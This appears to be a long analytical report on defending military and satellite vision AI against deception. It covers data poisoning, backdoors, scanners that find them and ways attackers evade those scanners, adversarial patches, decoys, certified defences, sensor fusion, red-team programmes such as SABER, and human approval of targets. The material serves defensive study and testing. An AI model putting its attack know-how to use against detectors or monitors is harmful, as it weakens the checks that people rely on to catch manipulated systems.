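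Signatures are not enough to protect satellites that train a model together. *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026) warns that a single compromised satellite can plant a backdoor in the shared model while the model still appears accurate. The group can compare each member's update with the others and reject those that differ too much. But an uncompromised satellite's update may also look unusual because the satellite has been out of contact or because radiation has corrupted its computer's memory. *FractalNet-Based Heterogeneous Federated Learning for Orbital Edge Intelligence in Satellite Mega-Constellations* (2026) proposes using the same checks for radiation faults and attacks, which makes sense when the immediate response to either is to discard the update. According to *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), distinguishing old data from deliberate manipulation within the limits of an onboard computer was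 still an open problem in October.

Rollback means keeping an earlier, tested model on board and returning to it when the new one makes errors. A satellite could store several models as small as Φ-Sat-1's. But rollback only works if someone notices the errors and the earlier model is clean. If an attacker poisoned the archive years ago, every stored model may contain the same backdoor. The SPARTA entry on poisoning advises keeping trusted copies of the training data as well as the models, and warns that repairs may miss some of the affected behaviour.

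Onboard monitors can shorten the time before someone notices a problem. Shigol and colleagues suggest, for example, a small autoencoder, a network trained to compress normal data and then rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar data badly, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. A large error doesn't show whether the cause is an attack, a failing sensor or a scene that nobody had photographed before, but the monitor can mark the data for priority on the next contact with the ground.

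Cross-checks on the ground are probably the best answer to an attack like the painted cloud. Ground staff could run a larger model on the same image and compare the results, but only if they have the image. A satellite could send down a random 1% of the pictures it rejects. If it photographed a painted site once a day, the chance of catching at least one false rejection within a month would be

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26.

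Thumbnails would work better. Shrinking every rejected picture to a sixteenth of its width and height would cut the data to about 0.4% of the original, and an analyst could still tell cloud from open ground. Camouflaging the paint would then help expose the attack, because the thumbnail would show clear land labeled "cloudy". To counter false fires, Salkield and colleagues propose comparing the same broadcast as received at several stations, so that an attacker would have to deceive all of them at once.

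When the checks disagree, the satellite needs a dependable fallback. Shigol and colleagues advise wrapping each model in conventional control software that takes over with fixed rules under abnormal conditions. A satellite might stop using its cloud detector and send every image of a priority area, or stop approaching another spacecraft and back away. SPARTA describes a broader version called cyber-safe mode, in which the satellite shuts down inessential functions and runs from a protected copy of its software.

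Fallback modes can also become targets. SPARTA warns that an attacker may feed a satellite false readings to trigger its protective responses. A reconnaissance satellite that enters a safe mode whenever its monitor raises an alarm will survive, but it will also stop taking pictures, which may be all the attacker wanted. The designers therefore have to consider what an attacker would gain by deliberately triggering each automatic response, and keep the camera working under simple rules wherever that is safe.

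## Which technical defences work, and what do they cost?

The fallback rules on a satellite limit the damage after a model has failed. Developers can also make failure less likely by protecting the training data, hardening the model or checking its inputs. No published defence stops every attack, and the drawbacks vary widely. In one test, a training method raised a detector's average confidence in cars that carried printed adversarial patches from 0.38 to 0.75, and lowered it by only 0.04 on ordinary cars. Splitting the training data to keep spare models in reserve, by contrast, made RAND's models easier to fool.

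### Signing and checking the data

The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends computing, for every file, a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer should sign the originals, and anyone who later changes a picture should sign the new version. A ledger that nobody can rewrite should record where each picture came from and what happened to it. If the database fails its check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit everything.

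Checking hashes protects well against an intruder who edits stored pictures, and it also helps with public collections whose pictures sit on many websites. The agencies estimate that an attacker can often buy enough expired web domains to poison such a collection for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. If the publisher lists a hash for each picture, developers can discard any that have changed. They will lose some pictures that changed for innocent reasons, and they will need extra storage because every permanently cropped or resized copy becomes a new entry.

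A digital signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody signed it. A contractor's false label passes the check if it was in the file before signing, and so does a genuine photograph of a tank with a staged red star.

Auditing labels by hand can catch the contractor, but slowly. Take the earlier example of 100,000 pictures, in which an attacker relabelled 20 launchers under camouflage nets as trucks. Someone who rechecks a random 1% of the collection has a chance of

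1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

of seeing even one of the 20. At 30 seconds a picture, that takes about eight hours, and checking the whole collection takes 833. Rechecking only the pictures labelled "launcher" would find none of them, because the false labels put them among the trucks.

The agencies also recommend software that removes statistically unusual examples. In the launcher example, this could backfire. Of the 25 pictures of netted launchers, 20 are now labelled "truck", so a filter that looks for labels that differ from those of similar pictures would flag the five correct ones. Deleting those automatically would leave only the mislabelled pictures, so a person should check them first.

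Another recommendation is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. In this case, sixteen more correctly labelled pictures of netted launchers would be enough, but thousands of extra pictures of cars would not. Collections are often enlarged by adding slightly varied copies of every picture, but this would copy the false labels too.

For models already in use, NSA and its partners suggest that a slow decline in accuracy probably means conditions have changed, while an abrupt one points to an attack. This rule is unreliable in war because snow or a new paint scheme can change a drone's images overnight, and an attacker can poison data gradually.

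### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

An army that downloads a model without its training data can't audit that data, so the US intelligence programme TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis checks the model's adjustable numbers for odd statistics. It is quick but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion uses software to search for a small pattern that makes the model mistake one type of object for another. If a pattern works suspiciously well, the model may have a backdoor.

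Searching a detector this way is slow because there are many boxes, object types and positions to try. Older scanners took about 50 hours per model. ODSCAN, a scanner from one of the TrojAI teams, finishes in a few hundred seconds. It first picks the pairs of object types most likely to be involved in a backdoor, then adjusts the shape and colours of a patch, concentrating on the boxes that respond most. On 594 detectors, 290 of them with backdoors, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from simpler image models.

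Nearly half the models in that test had backdoors, which flatters the scanner. Suppose an army scans 1,000 public models of which ten have backdoors, and the scanner is wrong 6% of the time on both kinds. It will catch about nine of the ten and also flag 59 clean models, so only about one alarm in seven will be right. Many clean detectors have learned shortcuts that a patch can exploit more than half the time, which makes them hard to tell from sabotaged ones. (Such an alarm isn't entirely wasted, since an enemy could exploit the shortcut too.)

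Attackers can also design backdoors to escape the search, and one TrojAI team built a method called GRASP that did this against scanners relying on gradients. Scanners may also be weaker against triggers that work only some of the time. Four scanners that had been perfect on one set of language models did worse when the triggers were less reliable, in one case little better than guessing, although that test had only 12 models. In an earlier test on question-answering models, most scanners' performance dropped very little.

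Scanning for triggers also misses attacks that don't use them, such as deleting every winter picture of a launcher from the training data. Repairing a model is even less certain than scanning it. A method called FeatureRE cut the success rate of triggers in image classifiers to 0.26%, but removing them completely remains an unsolved problem.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the most common way to harden a model against evasion. Before the model learns from a picture, the training program attacks that picture. In symbols, it looks for the numbers w that minimise the average of

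max L(w; x + δ),

where x is a picture, δ is any change within a set limit, and the maximum is over all such changes. The model therefore learns from the worst version of each picture that the program can find. This takes much more computing than ordinary training, because the program has to compute an attack at every step.

Defences can greatly reduce a model's accuracy when it is not under attack. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) trained versions of SSD, a fast detector from 2016, and ran six attacks on each, using full knowledge of the model. The table shows mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100.

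| Training | Clean pictures | Worst of six attacks | Mildest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 0 | 2 |
| Adversarial | 64 | 15 | 38 |
| Lipschitz design | 65 | 1 | 14 |
| Both | 61 | 13 | 54 |

The Lipschitz design builds the limit into the network. It restricts each layer so that, for a constant K,

change in output ≤ K × size of the change in input.

In the simple detector used earlier to explain patches, if all 10,000 weights have size 0.01, then K is 1. Changing every pixel by 0.02 is a change of overall size 2, and it moved the detector's total by 2, the most that a change of that size could. A truck whose total started well above 2 would still have been detected. The design therefore helps only if training also gives real objects a large margin.

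On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the strictest Lipschitz version scored just 3 points lower on clean pictures and raised precision under weaker attacks from 21–35 to 65–76. Training took about twice as long, but the finished detector runs at normal speed. A bigger drawback for armies is that developers can't start from ordinary pretrained weights, as Ukraine's developers do.

Newer and larger models still lose accuracy on clean images when they are hardened against attack. In *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares hardened image classifiers with ordinary ones, the hardened models scored 50–84% on clean ImageNet photographs, against about 94% for the reference model. Under attack, they scored 26–64%. Models that navigate by matching camera images to known places have the same problem, but *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) describes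 a method that reduces the loss. It gave two models 47% and 55% accuracy under attack while lowering their clean accuracy by less than 5 points. Plain adversarial training did better under attack but lowered clean accuracy by 13 or 14 points.

Most of these figures come from attacks that change every pixel slightly, which an enemy on the ground can't do. A defence against one attack may also do little against another. *AdROD* (2026) tested detectors for self-driving cars and found that adversarial training helped less when the patch differed from those in training, and least when the object also differed. Its own defence, a group of models working together, cut the attacks' success rate to about 9% with a modest loss of precision. RobustDet, which adds a component that recognises attacked images, still loses at least 20 points of precision under attack, according to *Multi-Task Consistency-based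 Detection of Adversarial Attacks*.

### A cheaper method for aerial detectors

Military developers often have few labelled images, and adversarial training works poorly with small datasets. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 780 training images from a camera above a street. Adversarial training was unstable and gave poor results, so the team tried a simpler method: they pasted patches of random noise onto the cars and, for part of the training, blacked out everything else. While the ground is blacked out, the detector can't learn to rely on it, as Shaya found that radar models did.

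The table gives the average confidence in cars. The middle columns are for digital patches that the attacker computed either without knowing about the defence or specifically to defeat it.

| Detector | No patch | Defence unknown | Defence known | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

At the usual confidence threshold of 0.50, the ordinary detector would miss most of the patched cars and ARMOR would find most of them. ARMOR needs no labels beyond the boxes that developers already draw. It also worked on a 5-megabyte model small enough for a drone. That model's confidence was still 0.68 with the patch.

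Motion blur is a more serious weakness. It lowered ARMOR's confidence in cars without a patch to 0.65, while the ordinary detector stayed at 0.95. On a fast drone, the defence might therefore harm detection more than the occasional patch would. The strongest attack designed against ARMOR also lowered its confidence to 0.48, just under the threshold. Even so, the ARMOR results are the best evidence so far that a developer with a few hundred pictures can make a printed patch less effective.

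### What a certificate guarantees

Defences that work in tests may fail against an attack nobody has tried. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against patches by drawing lines across each picture, blacking out one side of a line at a time, and running the detector on what is left. Wherever the patch is, some line should leave it entirely on the blacked-out side. If the detector can still recognise the vehicle from what remains visible, the patch can't hide it. The defence reduced ordinary performance by about 1% and certified 10–40 percentage points more objects than the previous method. But 20 lines require 40 extra runs of the detector per frame. The main guarantee covers a single patch, and masking a patch on a vehicle's roof may leave little of the vehicle visible.

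Randomized smoothing covers small changes to the whole picture. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the size of change that the answer is proof against as

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of how often the top two answers appear, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is 0.32. A change of that size spread evenly over 10,000 pixels alters each by 0.0032, less than one step on an ordinary 256-level brightness scale. A patch that changed 100 pixels by half the brightness range would have size 5, far above the guaranteed limit of 0.32.

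Smoothing also needs too much computing power for most drones. Lébé and colleagues cite a smoothed detector that needs 2,000 runs for each result, which would take about 67 seconds per frame at 30 runs a second. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, made certification up to 494 times faster on small computers, but for models that label whole images rather than find objects in them.

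Patch certificates for such classifiers also have limits. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that a leading type can't usefully certify any ImageNet picture once the patch covers about a quarter of it. *CertMask* (2025), a faster method, leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work, though a drone faces both.

### Changing or questioning the input

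Software can also disrupt an attack before the picture reaches the model. Computed attack patterns tend to work at one size, so Zhang and colleagues recommend enlarging and shrinking each picture, running detectors at several scales and combining the results. Running one detector at full, half and quarter width takes 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 1.31 times as much computing as full width alone, though a pass at double width would add another 4 times. The researchers expected hardly any patch to work at every scale, but they based this on patches failing when their size changed, not on a trial of the combined system. Using more scales also gives the detector more chances to mistake other objects for targets, such as a shed for a truck.

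One type of defence compresses the image to remove fine detail, and another finds patches and blanks them out. Wang and colleagues tested both types. The detector's average confidence stayed below 0.50 against patches computed without knowledge of the defence, and fell to 0.30 or lower against patches computed with that knowledge. The patterns were smooth enough to survive compression, and in one example the patch-finding software located only one of two patches.

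A monitor for unfamiliar inputs does not alter the input, but warns when it differs too much from the training data. In RAND's tests on voice recordings, a model that identified speakers was right 82% of the time. Adding static cut this to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate cut it to 32%. A computed adversarial attack, injected digitally, only cut it to 70%. On a simple statistical plot, the crude manipulations formed clearly separate groups, while the computed attack was much harder to distinguish. A monitor would therefore likely have caught the attacks that reduced accuracy most.

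A drone's monitor must rarely raise false alarms to be useful. If it flags 1% of ordinary frames at 30 frames a second, it raises 18 false alarms a minute. It also has to examine the whole frame, because a monitor that checks only the boxes a detector draws will miss any truck the detector didn't box.

### Spare models and scrambled pixels

RAND also tried to make its model harder to copy. In the first trial, Zhang and colleagues divided the training data among three models, so that the defender could deploy one and replace it if an enemy stole it, leaving the enemy with knowledge of a model no longer in use.

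Each model was weaker because it had learned from only a third of the data. Under a black-box attack, the three models were right 10–12% of the time, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it. An attacker with full knowledge of the single model had reduced its accuracy to 8%. Spare models would therefore raise accuracy under attack by 2–4 percentage points if a theft occurs and lower it by 6–8 points if none does. If accuracy under attack is all that matters, they are worth using only when the chance of theft is above roughly 60–80% and the defender would notice the theft.

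RAND didn't try training every spare on all the data and giving each a different backbone. This might work better, since attacks transfer less well between backbones.

The second trial scrambled the pixels in a secret order before passing them to the model. This made attacks much less effective, but the model lost 20% of its accuracy because image networks recognise local patterns such as edges and corners, which scrambling breaks up. Every drone would also have to carry the secret order, so an enemy who captured one could look for it.

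### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion, which combines the reports of several sensors into one judgement, can catch a deception that works on only one of them. Suppose three sensors each detect a real target 90% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote, which needs at least two detections, succeeds with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

If an enemy hides the target completely from one sensor, the other two must both detect it, which happens 0.9² = 81% of the time. A rule that accepts a report from any one sensor detects more real targets but also raises more false alarms on empty ground. The last two rows of the table assume that each sensor raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

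| Situation | Majority vote reports a target | Any-sensor rule reports a target |
|---|---|---|
| Real target, no deception | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Real target hidden from one sensor | 81% | 99% |
| Real target hidden from two sensors | 0% | 90% |
| Nothing there, no deception | 0.7% | 14.3% |
| Decoy that always fools one sensor | 9.8% | 100% |

The any-sensor rule suits a system that sends reports to a person. In a weapon that attacks without confirmation, it would let anyone who can fool one sensor choose what the weapon hits.

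All these figures assume that the sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that all three sensors fail in the same 5% of scenes, and that each still detects 90% of targets overall. Under the any-sensor rule, the system then detects 95% of targets instead of 99.9%, so it misses 50 times as many. Adding a fourth sensor that failed in the same scenes would barely help.

### Why tracking does better than voting

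Zhang and colleagues use the fatal Uber crash of 2018 to show how sensors can fail together. Two of the car's three sensor systems (lidar, radar and a camera) failed to correctly identify a woman walking a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact. A majority vote among the sensors would also have failed, because the scene was unusual for more than one of them.

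The software made this worse because it seems to have used whichever sensor reported last instead of combining them. It also treated anything it classed as "other" as stationary. Uber later changed the software so that relabelling an object no longer erased its earlier positions. US accident investigators reported that the updated system would have prevented the collision.

The kind of tracker RAND recommends matches detections by position before it considers their labels. Suppose a detector reports a truck, then a second later a building 12 metres farther along the road, then a second after that a truck another 12 metres on. Software that starts a new track whenever the label changes never has two positions to compare. A tracker that matches by position can calculate that the object is moving at 12 metres a second and so can't be a building.

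Tracking can combine weak evidence over time in a way that separate votes can't. After each look, the software multiplies the odds that a target is present by

chance of these reports if there is a target / chance of them if there isn't.

With the sensors above, a detection multiplies the odds that a target is present by 0.9/0.05 = 18, and a miss multiplies them by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 100, and a pattern hides the target from the camera while the other two sensors detect it. Each look then multiplies the odds by 18 × 18 × 0.105, or about 34. The probability rises to 25% after one look and 92% after two.

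The same arithmetic can make the tracker highly confident in a wrong answer. If the enemy hides the target from two sensors, each look multiplies the odds that a target is present by about 0.2. Repeated looks help only if they add new information, for example from a different angle. A tracker that learned to give less weight to a sensor that kept disagreeing with the others would still favour the two deceived sensors.

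RAND did not build and test such a system, so the case for it rests on this reasoning and one well-documented accident. The system needs little extra computing, but the sensors cost money. A large ground vehicle can carry radar and lidar, but a $400 drone can't. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were still limited to one type of sensor at a time, but the coatings and emitters on the Chinese army's list of methods are meant to deceive several types.

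## How should planners test and operate systems that an enemy will try to deceive?

Since no defence stops every attack, planners need to learn where a system fails before the enemy does, and decide how far to rely on it. Accuracy scores are a poor guide because enemy vehicles won't appear the way they do in a test collection. A better test is to have skilled people try to deceive the system in the field. DARPA's SABER programme awarded contracts for such tests in 2026 but does not appear to have published any results.

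### A threat assessment for a reconnaissance drone

Zhang and colleagues recommend asking whether the enemy wants to interfere with a system, what it could plausibly do, what resources that would take, and how the defender could respond. An assessment should also cover what the enemy knows, since that affects what it can do, and how much harm a mistake would cause, since that affects the right response.

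A hypothetical drone uses an ordinary camera and a thermal one to search farmland and woods for truck-mounted missile launchers. An onboard detector picks out possible launchers and sends a picture of each to an analyst, who can pass the location to an artillery unit.

The enemy mainly wants the drone to miss launchers, perhaps only for the half-hour a launcher needs to drive out, fire and leave. False reports would also help the enemy by taking up the analyst's time or drawing fire onto empty fields. The enemy could also have a political reason to cause an incident with an autonomous weapon. Senator Gallego (2026) warned that other countries might respond to such an incident by restricting American bases or overflights.

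The enemy knows what its launchers look like from every side and can learn the drone's habits by watching it. If a drone of this type has ever crashed in enemy territory, planners should assume that the enemy has the detector. The enemy can cover, paint or move its launchers, but it can't choose the drone's height or angle.

| Enemy's option | What it has to know | What it costs | Likely result |
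|---|---|---|---|
| Park under nets among trees | Roughly when the drone flies | Little money, some delay before firing | Missed launchers |
| Put out inflatable decoys | What a launcher looks like | About $10,000 each, at the price quoted earlier for an inflatable vehicle | False reports |
| Print a computed pattern | The detector, or a good copy | Weeks of expert work, perhaps repeated after each update | Lower confidence at short range |
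| Poison the training data | Where the developer gets its images | An insider, or years of staged behaviour | Misses that ordinary tests don't reveal |

A missed launcher could destroy an airfield. A false report wastes half a minute if the analyst rejects it and a salvo of shells if the analyst accepts it. On these assumptions, nets and decoys deserve attention first, because they are cheap and need no knowledge of the model. Poisoning comes next because it is hard to detect, and the computed pattern comes last.

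The assessment can also reveal weaknesses outside the detector. At 30 seconds a picture, the analyst can check 120 an hour. Suppose the drone normally sends 60 an hour and passes over each place four times in that time. Twenty decoys would add 80 pictures, bringing the total to 140, and the analyst would fall behind by 20 every hour. If the software grouped pictures of the same spot into one report, the decoys would add only 20 reports, and the analyst could keep up. Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide objects and left decoys for later research, so their conclusion that attacks on AI pose little operational risk doesn't cover decoys.

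### What an accuracy test leaves out

Suppose the drone's detector finds 95% of launchers in the open but only 40% of those under nets, and 5% of the test pictures show nets. Its overall recall is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.92.

If the enemy puts every launcher under a net, recall falls to 40%, although the detector hasn't changed. Adding test pictures with the same share of nets would make the 92% more precise but no better at predicting recall in war, because the enemy decides how often nets appear there. Planners should measure recall separately for each condition the enemy can easily create, and plan around the lowest figure.

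A long run of successful trials has the same limitation. If a detector finds the launcher on 300 test flights in a row, its failure rate is probably below 1%, since a detector that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of succeeding on all 300. But this estimate applies to wartime flights only if they resemble the test flights, and the enemy will try to make them different.

Poisoning can also defeat a field test. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), gives the example of an intruder who alters retraining data so that a model performs badly in one environment but still does well on test ranges. A developer who always tests at the same desert range could miss a fault that appears only in woodland.

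Breaking results down by condition also works only for conditions the testers have thought of. To find the others, testers need a red team, a friendly group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses.

### SABER

SABER is DARPA's attempt to build such a team for military AI and show how it should work. An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), focused on defences. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations of attacks have taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings. RAND's outdoor test of patches suggests that these results may overstate what an enemy could do with a single method. But few researchers have combined methods, for example by hacking into a network to copy a detector and printing a pattern designed against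 it.

Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links, the stored training images or the surroundings. Bastian (2025) told bidders in the presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that AI red-teaming under operational conditions did not exist.

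That was an exaggeration, because in late 2023 Australian scientists had attacked British and American robotic ground vehicles at a training area in South Australia, using electronic warfare and simulated attacks on cameras and navigation. A Pentagon official called it "rigorous red teaming" (Cooper, 2024, *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*). According to Bastian, the Pentagon lacked a permanent red-teaming capability, with suitable tools, a test ground and rules for certifying the teams.

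SABER has two exercises. In the first, a vehicle drives itself across rough ground to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, the red team tries to make reconnaissance and strike missions by rotary-wing drones fail. These drones use AI to continue their missions when electronic warfare cuts them off from their operators. The red team will probably find it harder to place a printed pattern where a drone will see it, because a drone can approach from any direction, while the ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths.

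The red team may break into a network to steal or alter a model, but it may not take over the steering directly, because that would test ordinary cybersecurity. It gets no passwords or model weights in advance. However, DARPA told bidders that the exercises would compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last of which presumably means the attacker can't query the model. This comparison could show how much secrecy protects a real vehicle. RAND could only estimate that effect using tiny photographs. The red team will also try poisoning the data used for retraining, and it will vary how conspicuous its attacks are.

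DARPA scores the red team by

1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C),

where P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. Suppose a is 0.5 and the other two are 0.25. An attack that cuts the vehicle's speed to 40% of normal, with T and C both at 0.2, scores 1/0.30, or 3.3. One that cuts it to 10%, with T and C at 0.8, scores only 2.2. The formula therefore favours attacks that an army could afford to use often.

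DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above the first experiment's by the end of each exercise. In this example, the cheaper attack could meet that target with T and C near zero, even if the vehicle went no slower than before. Planners would learn more from seeing the three figures separately. The red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers, but SABER doesn't develop defences, so planners would also have to arrange repairs themselves.

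The 24-month programme consists of four months of preparation, two nine-month exercises and two months to finish. Each exercise includes four experiments of at least a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. DARPA had expected to start in November 2025, but the first contracts date from 1 February 2026. Lockheed Martin received one worth $4.7 million, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. BAE Systems received another, worth $3.9 million and running until the end of January 2028, according to HigherGov (2026), which lists 51 bids. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

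If the 24 months run from February 2026, the ground exercise began in June and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will last until November 2027. On that schedule, three of the four ground experiments should be finished by December 2026. The programme's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, still describes the operational risks as largely unknown. Much of the work is classified, and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may never see the most useful numbers.

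### Where a system may act alone

Planners don't have to wait for SABER to limit the harm from a deception. One way is to let a system act without a person only where a mistake would do little damage. If destroying a real launcher is worth B and attacking something else does harm C, an attack is worthwhile only when the probability p that the target is real satisfies

p > C / (B + C).

If the wrong target would probably be an empty field, C might be a tenth of B, and a probability of just over 9% would be enough. Near a village, C might be 99 times B, and the system would need to be more than 99% sure. (Law and policy may forbid an attack that passes this test.)

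A detector's confidence score is a poor substitute for p when the enemy uses decoys. Suppose an area contains ten launchers and twenty decoys, and the detector gives a score above 0.95 to 90% of the launchers and 60% of the decoys. Nine launchers and twelve decoys then score above 0.95, so only 43% of these high-scoring objects are launchers. The enemy can lower this percentage by adding decoys. Permission to act alone should therefore depend on intelligence about decoys as well as on the detector's score.

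Geographical limits need a safety margin because a drone may be wrong about its position. The inertial sensors in the earlier example drifted 1.8 kilometres in ten minutes. A drone that had relied on them for that long should stop acting alone at least 1.8 kilometres inside the boundary of its permitted area. A time limit also helps because the drift grows with time and civilians or soldiers may have moved since the planners last checked.

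A system can also abstain, or give no answer, when it is unsure. What it should do next depends on its job. A reconnaissance drone can send the picture to a person and look again from another angle, which takes a little time and communication capacity. If a strike drone abstains, it spares the target, so an enemy can protect a vehicle by making the drone unsure. Abstaining may still be the right choice near civilians, but planners should count abstentions the enemy causes as successful deceptions when they estimate how many drones they need.

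If abstentions suddenly become common, the reconnaissance drone can switch to simpler rules. It could stop judging what is a launcher and photograph every warm, truck-sized object within 200 metres of a road. This would produce many more pictures, and the drone could still miss a launcher with a cold engine. But the enemy would have to defeat a different rule, and the operators would know what the drone was looking for.

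### What a human approver can catch

In October 2026, four driverless vehicles from DARPA's RACER programme searched a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. (One bidder's question to DARPA named RACER as the vehicle that SABER would attack.) Software drove the vehicles and made the detections, and an operator received a cropped picture of each one, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. The vehicles could not fire without the operator's approval. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that further tests, involving soldiers, were due in December.

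An operator who sees only what the software flags can't correct a miss, as with the Hornet. If ten launchers are under nets and the detector finds 40% of them, even a perfect operator can approve only four. Zhang and colleagues' scenario has the same gap because people review only positive detections.

The number of false positives that human approval removes depends on the type of deception and the time available. Decoys fool people more easily than printed patterns do, and cropping the picture makes decoys even harder to detect because it removes clues such as the lack of tyre tracks or crew.

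Suppose an operator with plenty of time reviews the nine launchers and twelve decoys that the detector reported earlier, and approves 90% of the launchers and 25% of the decoys. That leaves about eight launchers and three decoys, so 73% of the approved targets are real. If the operator is rushed and approves 75% of the decoys, nine decoys remain and the share falls to 47%, only slightly above the 43% from the detector alone.

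Armies are deliberately shortening the time for such decisions. During an exercise in Morocco in 2026, an American officer told CBS News (2026) that a decision took three minutes with AI software and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person still approved the target. A second drone 5 kilometres away, flying at 25 metres a second, would need 3 minutes and 20 seconds just to arrive for another look, which is longer than the whole decision took. The officer gave no figures on whether the faster decisions were as accurate. Planners could require a second view of the types of target that the enemy can imitate cheaply, even if it takes longer.

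Planners could also test how well operator approval works. During training, staff could mix pictures of known decoys into an operator's queue and record how many the operator approves when given 30 seconds per picture and when given five. They could also add frames in which the software found nothing, so that someone regularly checks whether it missed anything. SABER may provide some evidence on this, because DARPA told bidders that it would judge the red team partly by its effect on a human supervisor's decisions.

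### Keeping something back for wartime

Air forces have long kept some radar modes unused in peacetime so that an enemy can't prepare for them. An army can similarly keep a camouflage pattern or a type of thermal cover for its vehicles in storage, so that the enemy has no images of it to train detectors on before a war starts.

The army's own detectors and those of its allies won't recognize the pattern either, which raises the risk of friendly fire. Training the army's detectors on secret pictures of the pattern would reduce that risk, but the enemy could steal the pictures. A new pattern may work only until the enemy retrains its detectors, so an army should save its best pattern for an operation in which a few days of surprise would matter.

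Reserve models involve a similar compromise. Keeping a model off every drone that might crash in enemy territory would protect it from capture, and unlike RAND's spares, it could still be trained on all the data. However, a model that never flies is not tested in operation and may not recognise vehicles that have appeared since its training, so developers need to keep testing it on new video from drones in use.

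### Noticing a deception and responding to it

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the battle between radar and jamming in the Second World War that speed matters in noticing that the enemy has defeated a system, withdrawing it and fielding a replacement. They estimate how long each step takes for an AI system as follows.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the deception | Highly variable |
| Develop a software patch, countermeasure or new tactics | Days to weeks |
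| Install a software update | Hours |
| Train people in the change | Weeks |

These are broad estimates from 2022, not wartime measurements. The few hours for an update cover only its installation. The developer must first collect examples, retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse at something else.

The first step, noticing the deception, can take longest, especially when the detector misses launchers. Decoys are easier to learn from because each one an analyst recognises provides a labelled example for retraining. Zhang and colleagues say that noticing a deception depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people make spot checks. Suppose 20 drones fly each day, and each day one films a launcher that its detector misses. A team that reviews the video from two randomly chosen flights a day has a 10% daily chance of including that flight, and will need ten days on average.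 Reviewing five flights a day would cut the average to four days. Halving the six-hour installation time would save only three hours.

This kind of review is possible only if the drone keeps its raw video as well as the pictures its detector selected. At 8 megabits a second, a ten-hour flight takes up 36 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Planners can use the enemy's actions to choose which video to review. When a launcher fires, its location becomes known, and staff can check whether any drone filmed that spot in the hours before. If one did, the team has found both a miss and a training example. The recordings need encryption, because an enemy who recovered them could see which of its disguises had worked. Drones that destroy themselves in an attack would have to transmit at least part of their video.

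Zhang and colleagues recommend a permanent support team that watches for patterns of failure. It would include someone who knows the enemy's equipment, an engineer who can retrain the model, and an operator who knows how crews actually use it. The team would also need authority to withdraw a model at once. If the engineer has to wait a week for permission, the enemy has another week to exploit the failure, however quickly the new software installs. The team should also practise against a red team so that commanders know how long a response takes.

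### What official rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic tests showing that autonomous weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. It lists spoofing and decoys as possible causes of failure. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. The directive doesn't set a pass mark, such as a minimum recall under attack. It calls for new tests after changes to a weapon, which could slow the rapid retraining needed to counter deception unless much of the testing is automated.

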